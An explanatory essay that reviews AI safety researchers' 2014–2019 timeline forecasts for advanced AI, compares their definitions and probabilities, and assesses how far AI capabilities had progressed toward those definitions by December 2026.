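# How the AI safety community's 2014 to 2019 forecasts of advanced AI look after GPT-3 and later systems

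## What were AI safety researchers forecasting in 2014 to 2019, and what could AI do then?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when some level of advanced artificial intelligence will arrive. Between 2014 and 2019, a small group of researchers and funders tried to put years and probabilities on its arrival. Most of them worried that such AI could do enormous harm, and their field, AI safety, studies how to prevent it. At the start of this period, computers had recently learned to recognise objects in photographs and would soon beat champions at the board game Go, but they could not yet write a usable page on request. In 2020 the AI company OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a program that performed many written tasks for which nobody had specifically trained it. Progress since then makes it possible to start checking the old forecasts, although most of the dates in them are still in the future.

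### The forecasters and why they wanted a date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, had worked since about 2003 on the alignment problem, which is how to make a very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, studied big questions about the future of civilisation, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) came out of that work. AI Impacts, which Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded in 2014, gathered evidence about when advanced AI might come and what it would do. Grace said it had about two full-time staff in an interview published as *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, made the risks of advanced AI a major priority in 2016. Safety researchers also worked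 at the organisations trying to build advanced AI, chiefly DeepMind, which Google owned, and OpenAI, then a non-profit with 60 researchers and engineers.

These people knew one another, which limits how much their agreement can prove. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out Open Philanthropy's forecast and explained that he had relied heavily on long conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He called them close friends and warned that they were not a representative sample. (Amodei later designed and led the research behind GPT-3.)

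Forecast dates mattered because they affected what was worth doing. Grace (2015) wrote in *The AI Impacts Blog*, "Seven years to prepare is very different from seventy years to prepare." In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky argued that a twenty-year window already counts as urgent for a funder, because philanthropy works by growing organisations and fields and so often takes decades to pay off. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI within that window was negligible, he would still have funded the area, but with lower priority. An earlier date also weakened an objection he had once given weight to, that safety research done at the time would be useless because future AI would work on quite different principles.

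In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI's staff reported that they now thought it more likely than before that advanced AI would arrive early. They expected fewer new organisations to have time to enter the field, so relations with the existing ones mattered more. They also thought the first very capable systems would probably resemble the machine learning systems of the time, so research on such systems deserved more attention. In the same period, Bostrom began a project at the Future of Humanity Institute on what the safety community could do if advanced AI came soon.

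### Probabilities and median dates

AI Impacts defined a timeline in its glossary as an expectation about how much time will pass before important AI events. An expectation can be anything from a hunch to a full probability distribution, which is far more useful.

A hypothetical forecaster might give advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Each figure covers every year up to its date, so she thinks there is a 40% chance that it arrives between 2030 and 2050, and a 20% chance that it arrives after 2100 or never. Her median date is 2050, meaning she thinks advanced AI is as likely as not to have arrived by then. She is not predicting that it will arrive in 2050, and she would be only mildly surprised to see it in 2035.

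Someone else could agree with her about 2030 and have a median date of 2040, or of 2120, because one point on the curve doesn't determine the rest. The best-known forecast of the period, Karnofsky's "at least 10%" within twenty years, gives only a minimum probability for one date, so it doesn't imply a median.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. A survey can fix the probability and ask for the year ("when will the chance reach 50%?") or fix the year and ask for the probability ("how likely is it within 25 years?"). Both forms ask about points on the same curve of probability over time. But in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), the two forms produced different forecasts on every question. Grace and colleagues had no good reason to prefer either form, so they averaged the two.

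### AGI, high-level machine intelligence and transformative AI

A probability also needs an event, and here the forecasters used at least three.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is the loosest of these terms. The usual definition, which Karnofsky took from Wikipedia, is a machine that could successfully perform any intellectual task a human being can, unlike "narrow" AI, which does one job. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) illustrates the difference with an imaginary "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs that would be superhuman at a few tasks, hopeless at most others, and unable to apply what it had learned in one domain to another. The same piece lists four possible tests: fooling judges in a half-hour conversation, making coffee in a stranger's house, earning a university degree as a student does, and being able to do economically important paid jobs. A machine might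 pass one of these tests years before another. OpenAI's 2018 Charter used something close to the jobs test, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Expert surveys used the term *high-level machine intelligence*, but its definition shifted over time. In a survey published in 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it as a machine that could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. Luke Muehlhauser gave a more precise definition in a study of AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, last updated in July 2016. He required the machine to match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He noted that people could change these numbers to suit other purposes. Someone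 interested in unemployment would want machines at human cost, while someone worried about losing control of AI might consider only a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and ignore cost. Grace and colleagues used a much stricter definition, which required unaided machines to accomplish *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers.

*Transformative AI* is Open Philanthropy's own term. Karnofsky defined it roughly as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the one that farming or industrialisation brought about. Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, and used it for his forecast. AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

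1. AI systems that could fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
2. AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or over half of total world wages, or both.
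3. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre, once it is advanced enough to be itself the main driver of such a transition.

The descriptions of scientific work and paid jobs are about what AI *could* do. Karnofsky noted that human scientists might well keep working alongside AI that could do the work without them. He also meant "transformative AI" to be an easier standard to meet than AGI or high-level machine intelligence, since a system that sped up science enormously could qualify even if it lacked many human abilities.

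Readers kept underestimating how large a change "transformative AI" meant. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, complained that people associated the term with the "fourth industrial revolution" of business writing. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the original industrial revolution changed these far more than the Black Death or the world wars did. The forecast is harder to check because he allowed that the change might not be visible by the forecast date. It might only be more or less locked in by then, as the effects of industrialisation perhaps were by 1810.

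Two people who expect the same future can therefore give different dates. Suppose both think that AI will do science unaided by 2035 and do every task more cheaply than people by 2065. If one is asked about transformative AI and the other about high-level machine intelligence as Grace and colleagues define it, the first will answer 2035 and the second 2065.

Grace and colleagues also asked some of the researchers in their survey when machines could be built to carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so this should happen no later than machines being able to do every task. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching the task milestone within 45 years and the occupation milestone within 122 years. A gap that large suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording of the question, so a forecast date from this period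 means little without the question's wording.

### Language models, training compute and scaling

Most of the AI discussed here consists of neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means repeatedly showing the network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the parameters to reduce them. A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in text. Predicting the next word well may require grammar, facts about the world or a little arithmetic, and a network learns some of each as its predictions improve.

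*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who built GPT-3 and described it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, worked out theirs with a simple rule. Text enters the model in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections costs twice as much again, which makes six operations in all. GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the total is

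6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

*Scaling* means improving a model by increasing its parameters, training text and compute while leaving the method largely unchanged. Between 2018 and early 2020, the largest language models of the main type grew from 100 million parameters to 17 billion, and Brown and colleagues observed that each increase brought some improvement.

### What AI could do between 2014 and 2019

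Excitement about AI in these years began with image recognition. In the ImageNet competition, programs label photographs, and a program fails on a photograph if the right label is not among its first five guesses. According to Karnofsky's review of recent progress, the best team's failure rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, caused the improvement. Speech recognition improved similarly, with errors on a standard set of telephone conversations falling from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015. Also in 2015, a single DeepMind system learned to play many Atari video games at a human-like level without special tuning for each.

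In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Karnofsky thought it debatable whether this should have surprised anyone, given the money and hardware behind the program. MIRI's staff wrote that AlphaGo was no great conceptual advance, but they were impressed by how few obstacles existing techniques had met when scaled up to a game so hard for people. They therefore lowered their estimate of how many new ideas would be needed to rival humans in other areas.

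These systems could still each do only a narrow range of tasks. AlphaGo could play Go but not discuss it, and researchers had trouble combining deep learning with step-by-step logical reasoning. Wiblin and Harris noted that, as of mid-2018, people were still substantially better than AI at the mobile game Angry Birds.

Language AI caught up in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the text of 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) showed passages that stayed coherent for a page or more. It also reported that about half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects, that it could do badly on technical ones, and that it sometimes wrote of fires burning under water. GPT-2 could answer questions, summarise and translate a little without training for those tasks, but it scored far below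 specialised systems. OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse.

### What GPT-3 changed

Until 2020, the standard way to make a language model useful was to train it on general text and then on thousands of examples of a particular task. Each new task needed its own examples and produced a separate version of the model. GPT-3 could often skip the second stage. The user typed an instruction or a few worked examples (say, three English words with their French translations), followed by a new case, and the model continued the pattern without any change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning.

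Their tests show how much size contributed. When given examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit ones, and about a quarter of four-digit ones. A 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit sums right about half the time and failed at nearly everything harder. Memorisation could not explain GPT-3's result, since a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-2 had scored 4%, while GPT-3 scored about 30% when given examples. GPT-3 could also use an invented word in a sentence after seeing it defined once. People trying to tell its short news articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

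GPT-3 also had clear limits. It contradicted itself in long passages, could not spell words backwards, and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. OpenAI could not tell whether it learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt or mostly recognised tasks from its training data.

GPT-3 makes a good dividing line because it showed new abilities with little change in method. It was essentially GPT-2 with over a hundred times as many parameters and far more training text, but it could pick up tasks from a few examples, an ability *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that scaling alone had produced such abilities. In 2016 Karnofsky had treated it as an open question whether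 AI would advance through many specialised insights or through a few methods that worked almost everywhere. GPT-3 was strong evidence for the second possibility, but it was not available to anyone making forecasts between 2014 and 2019.

In February 2019, GPT-2's developers predicted that more compute and data would improve performance on tasks like translation and summarising, so forecasters writing at the end of that year had a clue that those writing in 2015 lacked. Even after building GPT-3, Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up pure text prediction would run into limits, and they suggested adding images, learning from human judgements, and reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward.

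## What dates and probabilities did they state?

The safety community's forecasts from these years fit in one small table, and the earliest was the most careful. Most forecasters gave their figures in passing, in a podcast or an online question session, and said they might soon change their minds.

### Karnofsky's "at least 10%"

In May 2016 Karnofsky wrote that the only defensible position on the arrival of transformative AI was one of very high uncertainty. He had seen no data or argument that should make anyone confident about a date. He was still willing to claim a "nontrivial likelihood" that it would arrive within 20 years, which means by May 2036, and he explained what he meant by that:

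- He believed the probability was at least 10%, and he considered this view "moderately robust and stable". He was fairly, but not highly, confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also come out at 10% or more.
- He was highly confident that such an investigation would come out at 1% or more.

Karnofsky's remarks about robustness were about how much he expected further study to change his percentages, which were estimates about the world. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads doesn't expect to revise that estimate by studying the coin. If she gives a horse she has never heard of a 50% chance of winning, an hour of reading about the race might move her to 5% or 90%. Karnofsky's 10% was between these cases. He thought there was a real chance that a full investigation would produce an estimate of 5%, but very little chance that it would produce one of 0.5%.

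Since the figure was only a minimum, someone who put the chance at 12% and someone who put it at 60% could both have signed the statement. He outlined his reasoning, but it relied on conversations that nobody had documented, so readers could not retrace it and he did not expect to convince many people in a single post.

Karnofsky's claim was bold for 2016. He quoted Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, who had compared working to stop AI from turning evil to working on overpopulation on Mars, and who thought the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky found it plausible that Ng was right about certain forms of advanced AI, but he had looked for a systematic argument for this view and found none.

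Karnofsky gave a fuller account of his views much later, in reply to a December 2025 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) asked people who had known Open Philanthropy from the inside to correct Yudkowsky's harsh opinion of its forecasts. Karnofsky replied with figures he had written down by November 2021, which he said also broadly described his thinking for several years before that. He gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and a two-in-three chance by 2100. His figure for 2036 was still "at least 10%", but he added that he could sympathise with someone who said 40% or 50%, and would have trouble understanding anyone who went above 50% or below 10%.

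The person who made the best-known "soon" forecast of the period had a median date of about 2060, if he remembers correctly. But he didn't say how many years "several" covers, and his dates had changed a lot by 2025. A note from 2017 giving the same figures would be much better evidence than his memory.

### MIRI's statement about 2035

In April 2017 MIRI reported that its researchers had no consensus on timelines. It gave no percentage, but said that collectively they assigned "medium-to-high probability" to the research community not having developed AGI by, for example, 2035. On average, they considered AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. They cited AlphaGo, the money and talent flowing into the field, the growing number of researchers who took general intelligence seriously as a goal, and signs that the groups pursuing it could make a profit.

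If "medium-to-high" means 50% to 80%, MIRI gave AGI a 20% to 50% chance of arriving by 2035, but the range widens to 10% to 60% if the phrase means 40% to 90%. Knowing that the estimate had risen moderately doesn't narrow this down, because MIRI didn't say what the estimate was before.

MIRI described the arrival of AGI, which it gave as a reason for changing its plans, with an adjective rather than a number, but it was willing to forecast its own research progress numerically. In the same document, it predicted the year's progress in five areas on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and printed its predictions for 2015 and 2016 next to the scores it later gave itself. Five of those ten predictions matched the later scores exactly. The largest miss was on a topic called Vingean reflection, where MIRI predicted a 1 and later scored its progress as a 4.

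Some of MIRI's leaders put figures on other predictions about AI on the website Arbital. Rob B collected them in *Rob B's Shortform Feed*, warning that such gut numbers are vague and often change from one hour or day to the next. Some inconsistency between them was therefore to be expected, although it was also a sign that something was wrong.

### Three researchers answer questions

Paul Christiano, then working on safety at OpenAI, gave the most precise figures of the period in a podcast interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (October 2018). He put the chance that human labour would be obsolete at about 15% within 10 years and about 35% within 20. He said he usually thought about probabilities over these periods rather than a median, because they mattered most for decisions.

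These two figures leave 20 percentage points for the second decade. If human labour was still needed in October 2028, and he had learned nothing else in the meantime, 85 points would remain, so he would put the chance of the event happening in the next ten years at 20/85, or about 24%.

Christiano gave probabilities for the obsolescence of human labour, which is a demanding threshold, but he expected serious risk a little earlier. He expected a few years of extremely rapid change before machines could replace people entirely, and he thought people might make an irreversible mistake one or two years before that point.

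His numbers were tentative. He had them ready only because people had asked him before, and he expected to change them within a year, partly because he would have thought about the subject more. He considered his view extremely aggressive compared with the world at large, but near the middle among the people whose thinking he most respected. He found the arguments for both more and less aggressive views shaky, and he didn't think he had done the kind of analysis that would justify others deferring to him.

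AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) records an August 2019 interview with Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. According to its summary, Shah "very uncertainly" guessed that there was about a 50% chance of AGI within two decades, and gave a 30% to 40% chance that it would come by essentially current techniques. By these he meant roughly deep learning, combined in new ways and with much more computing power.

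In the transcript, Shah had been arguing that AGI would come from current techniques, and wasn't sure whether to attach a date. He then said two decades was plausible, "maybe 50% or something". When the interviewers asked how likely AGI was to arrive both within two decades and by current techniques, he said 30% or 40%. One of them, Asya Bergal, pointed out that his account depended on computing power growing fast enough. Shah agreed, said he didn't have good reasons for believing it would, and wondered aloud whether he should lower his figures a bit. The summary lists the figures he gave before that exchange.

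The transcript also shows that Shah's 30% to 40% was the chance that AGI would arrive within two decades and that current techniques would be responsible. Combined with his 50% chance of AGI in that period, this implies that if AGI did arrive by 2039, he thought it 60% to 80% likely that something like the deep learning of 2019 would have produced it. The summary alone could be read as giving 30% to 40% as the chance that current techniques would be responsible *if* AGI came within two decades, which would make the chance of both only 15% to 20%.

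Answering questions online in November 2019, MIRI researcher Buck Shlegeris said he would probably not be working on AI safety if he thought the chance of AGI within 50 years was below 30%. He was speaking for himself, not for MIRI. His answer implies that he presumably put the chance of AGI by 2069 at 30% or more. This is only a minimum, and it is consistent with a median date of either 2030 or 2080.

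### The statements side by side

In the table, "published" means the person's words appeared within a few months of being spoken or written, and "recalled" means someone described the belief years later.

| Who and when | Event | Date and probability | How firmly held | Published or recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, May 2016 | Transformative AI | At least 10% by 2036 | "At least 10%" with moderate robustness, "at least 1%" with high robustness | Published |
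| MIRI research staff, April 2017 | AGI | "Medium-to-high" probability that it has not arrived by 2035 | No consensus among staff | Published |
| Christiano, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, October 2018 | Human labour is obsolete | About 15% by 2028, about 35% by 2038 | Very uncertain, and expected to change the figures within a year | Published |
| Shah, interviewed by AI Impacts, August 2019 | AGI | About 50% by 2039, of which 30 to 40 points by roughly current techniques | Very uncertain, and considered lowering the figures during the interview | Published |
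| Shlegeris, November 2019 | AGI | 30% or more by 2069 (inferred) | A condition for his choice of work, with no forecast beyond it | Published |
| Karnofsky, "several years" before November 2021 | Transformative AI | 50% by 2060, about 67% by 2100 | Could sympathise with 25% or 75% for 2060 | Recalled in 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* |
| About two unnamed people close to Open Philanthropy, 2018 | Advanced AI, not further defined | No figure, but they wanted to take short timelines seriously | Unknown | Recalled in 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* |

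The earliest deadline in the table is Christiano's, in October 2028, so in December 2026 every one of these forecasts is still open.

These people disagreed less than their figures suggest. Machines that made human labour obsolete could do most paid jobs, so they would count as transformative AI under Karnofsky's definition, assuming they cost no more than people. Christiano must therefore have thought transformative AI at least as likely by any given date as the obsolescence of human labour. If his 20 points for the second decade are spread evenly, he gave transformative AI at least a 30% chance by May 2036. Karnofsky's "at least 10%" could mean 30% or more, but it could also mean 11%, so the published statements don't show how far apart the two men were.

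Shah's 50% is 15 points higher than Christiano's 35%, for a date only about ten months later. Some of that gap could be due to their definitions. Shah was forecasting AGI and Christiano the end of human labour, and AGI could come first if the early machines are too expensive, or not dexterous enough, to replace builders and nurses. Shah's readiness to change his figure could account for the rest.

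### Beliefs that nobody published

Several people in this community kept their views on timelines private. The most direct evidence comes from a participant in the 2025 discussion under Yudkowsky's post, who recalled attending a private talk in 2018. The talk was hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously and demanded confidentiality. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous.

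This is one anonymous person's memory of an event seven years earlier. It includes no names and no dates for the arrival of AI, so it can't show that anyone at the talk forecast the progress that followed. The participant also believed that this kind of secrecy did much to shape what Open Philanthropy signalled in public. The memory alone isn't enough to support that claim, and Karnofsky's publication of his 10% estimate two years before the talk is evidence against it.

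The fear that publishing could speed up AGI was fairly common. In 2017 MIRI decided to keep a new line of research private until at least the end of the year, partly to reduce the risk of bringing AGI slightly closer. It also thought that research groups in general should lean towards withholding results that might speed AGI up. MIRI was talking about technical work, and it published its view on timelines in the same document. But someone who worries that a technical result might hasten AGI could easily worry about a forecast too, because a respected researcher who announces a good chance of AGI within ten years gives investors and governments a reason to fund it.

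Funders had a different reason for keeping quiet. Another participant in the 2025 discussion had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which had a grant from Open Philanthropy. This researcher once asked an Open Philanthropy staff member what they believed about something, and the staff member declined to answer because they didn't want grantees to fit their opinions to the funder's. The researcher was frustrated and argued that the grantees already had strong opinions. A researcher whose salary depends on a funder may well move towards its forecast dates, and if many do, their agreement will look like independent confirmation. But if a funder doesn't state its views, grantees have to guess them and nobody can check them later.

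Others thought exact dates were a poor use of time. The same researcher thought that nobody knows when AGI will come, that "could be soon" is all technical work requires, and that further discussion mostly divides people. Yudkowsky, more rudely, had long told people to stop trading timelines as if they were astrological signs, and he thought it better to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things. He made no formal forecast, although he made a half-serious bet with the economist Bryan Caplan in 2017.

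Karnofsky's explanation was more practical. Forecasting well takes a lot of work, and he often tried to do only as much as he needed to make good decisions. He compared himself to a trader who can decide whether to buy a share and how to limit the risk without a probability for every price it might reach. For his purposes, a chance between 10% and 50% by 2036 was enough to justify urgent action, so he gained little from narrowing the range. This seems a reasonable way to run a grant programme, but it leaves outsiders with only a minimum probability to judge him by.

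Karnofsky also said in his defense that very few people at the time had disagreed with him in statements that were as specific as his and now look more correct. He remembered Yudkowsky's remarks as implying short timelines but being vague and hard to interpret. Karnofsky had an interest in saying this, but the table partly supports him. Christiano and Shah gave specific probabilities well above Karnofsky's minimum, though Christiano didn't think others should defer to him, and Shah began to doubt his own figures during the interview.

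Some people in the community did ask for more openness. *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, a post that circulated among them, urged readers to make their AGI timelines shorter and more explicit than they had been two years before. The person who remembered the confidential talk suggested publishing *hashes* of beliefs that have to stay secret. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. Anyone who has the text can easily check that it produces the code, but working backwards from the code to a long, unpredictable text is practically impossible. A forecaster in 2018 could have posted only the hash of her forecast, then released the forecast in 2026 so that everyone could confirm she hadn't altered it.

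She would have needed to add random characters to the text, because otherwise a reader could try "10% by 2030", "11% by 2030" and so on until one matched. Readers would also have to keep count of her codes, since a person who posts twenty different forecasts and reveals only the best one will seem unusually good at forecasting. If the hosts of the 2018 talk had used this method, they could now prove what they believed without having alerted anybody at the time.

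### Whose views are missing

Only MIRI's entry in the table represents an organisation's view, and it averages over researchers who disagreed. Karnofsky's figure was his own view, not Open Philanthropy's. Participants in the 2025 discussion differed slightly in how they remembered the beliefs of Open Philanthropy's staff. One thought a median about 30 years away fairly described the organisation around 2020. Another remembered that many staff had medians of less than 30 years, and objected that it makes little sense to ask what such a large and changing group "believed".

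The people in the table weren't a random sample of safety researchers either. Two of the first three, Karnofsky and the MIRI staff, wrote to explain their strategies to supporters. Shah is on record because AI Impacts interviewed him and four others, including Christiano. The project sought out prominent researchers who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would be developed safely (Bergal 2020, *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*). People who are optimistic about safety may expect advanced AI early or late, so it is hard to say which way this choice pushed the dates.

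Career choices probably made the AI safety field's forecast dates earlier. Shlegeris said he would probably leave the field if he thought AGI was unlikely within 50 years, and he believed many others working on AI safety felt similarly. He also described a talented person who thought AGI within 30 years was fairly improbable and took a more enjoyable job elsewhere. If people who expect AGI later tend to stay out of the field, those in it will give earlier dates on average than outsiders who have seen the same evidence.

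The table also leaves out many people who did give forecasts. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had been giving a date in public since before 2014, and in early 2020 journalists reported on a poll of OpenAI's staff. Legg and OpenAI's staff were closer to building large AI systems than most of the people in the table, who mainly studied the risks or funded others who did.

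## Which of their definitions of advanced AI have been met by December 2026?

By December 2026, AI had not clearly met any of the forecasters' definitions of advanced AI, although it was much closer to meeting some than others. A mathematician working with AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and AI systems could finish some software tasks that take a skilled person a week.

| Definition | Verdict, December 2026 | Main reason |
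|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI: all the work of scientists, unaided, in developing another transforming technology | Not met, but close in parts of mathematics | People still choose the problems and judge most results |
| Transformative AI: the tasks behind most jobs or over half of wages, at similar cost | Not met | AI cannot yet be left alone with much ordinary office work, and many jobs are physical |
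| Transformative AI: AI-centred technology that itself drives the transition | Open | The economic figures show no such transition, but one could have begun |
| High-level machine intelligence: most professions (Müller and Bostrom) or 95% of occupations (Muehlhauser) | Not met | Both include a great deal of physical work |
| High-level machine intelligence: every task, better and more cheaply (Grace and colleagues) | Not met | A single task that people do better is enough to fail it |
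| AGI: most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter), or 95% of it | Not met | AI comes close only if the definition leaves out everything done away from a computer |

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of progress since GPT-3. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software and AI research, estimate how long each takes a human expert, and have a model attempt them. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in human working time, so a model with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a one-hour task.

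METR estimated a horizon of about nine seconds for GPT-3 and about four minutes for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. By early 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later and reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that its collection contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

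*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's results on a new collection with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the length of task that models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 16,000 times as long as GPT-3's nine seconds. That is about 14 doublings in six and a half years, or one every five to six months on average, so the recent pace is faster.

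Some of those doublings were much easier than others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

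The tasks are also tidier than real work, because METR must be able to score them. OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish, without human intervention, the research tasks its staff give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Staff also changed what they delegated, which may explain part of the improvement. These figures put the 50% horizon for real research at OpenAI near two to four hours, a tenth or less of the working week that METR's tasks suggest.

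The gap looks far larger if the agents have to succeed 80% of the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated from benchmark scores to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That was 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the one from Google's, which puts the internal figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. But some real requests are impossible to fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If more than one in five are impossible, no system can reach 80% at any task length. The 50% comparison is less sensitive to this problem and still shows a tenfold gap.

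### Could AI do all the work of scientists?

Karnofsky described AI that can do scientists' work without human help. He added the condition about human help to distinguish such systems clearly from the AI of 2016.

The best evidence that AI is approaching these definitions comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof came in a form that a computer can check line by line, and it passed that check.

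AI may have had less human help with the equations of fluid flow. In September OpenAI published a proof that these equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November the two mathematicians released a proof of blow-up with no outside force, again with a great deal of help from AI. Terence Tao discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

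So AI can do much of the hardest work in mathematics, but people picked these problems, and in the Riemann case a person also guided the search. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Developing a technology also requires deciding what is worth building, running physical experiments and interpreting messy results.

AI research has some of these features, and the companies measure how much of it their systems do. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, though a researcher's job involves much more than writing code. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by the time they would take a human and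 relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so OpenAI doesn't think its present systems can do a researcher's whole job.

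#### How much faster is AI research going?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, drew on unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can check this conclusion only in part, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

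If the figure of two is roughly right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by far more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.) Suppose training compute contributes *c* to progress each year and better methods contribute *a*, both measured on a logarithmic scale. If total progress doubles while *c* stays the same, the contribution from methods has to rise from *a* to 2*a* + *c*, which is more than double. If *c* and *a* started out equal, it has to triple. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

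Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and progress varies with the square root of each, making progress two to three times faster through more labour alone takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure further. Cotra estimates roughly ten times, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times, but this is weak support because people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without a tool.

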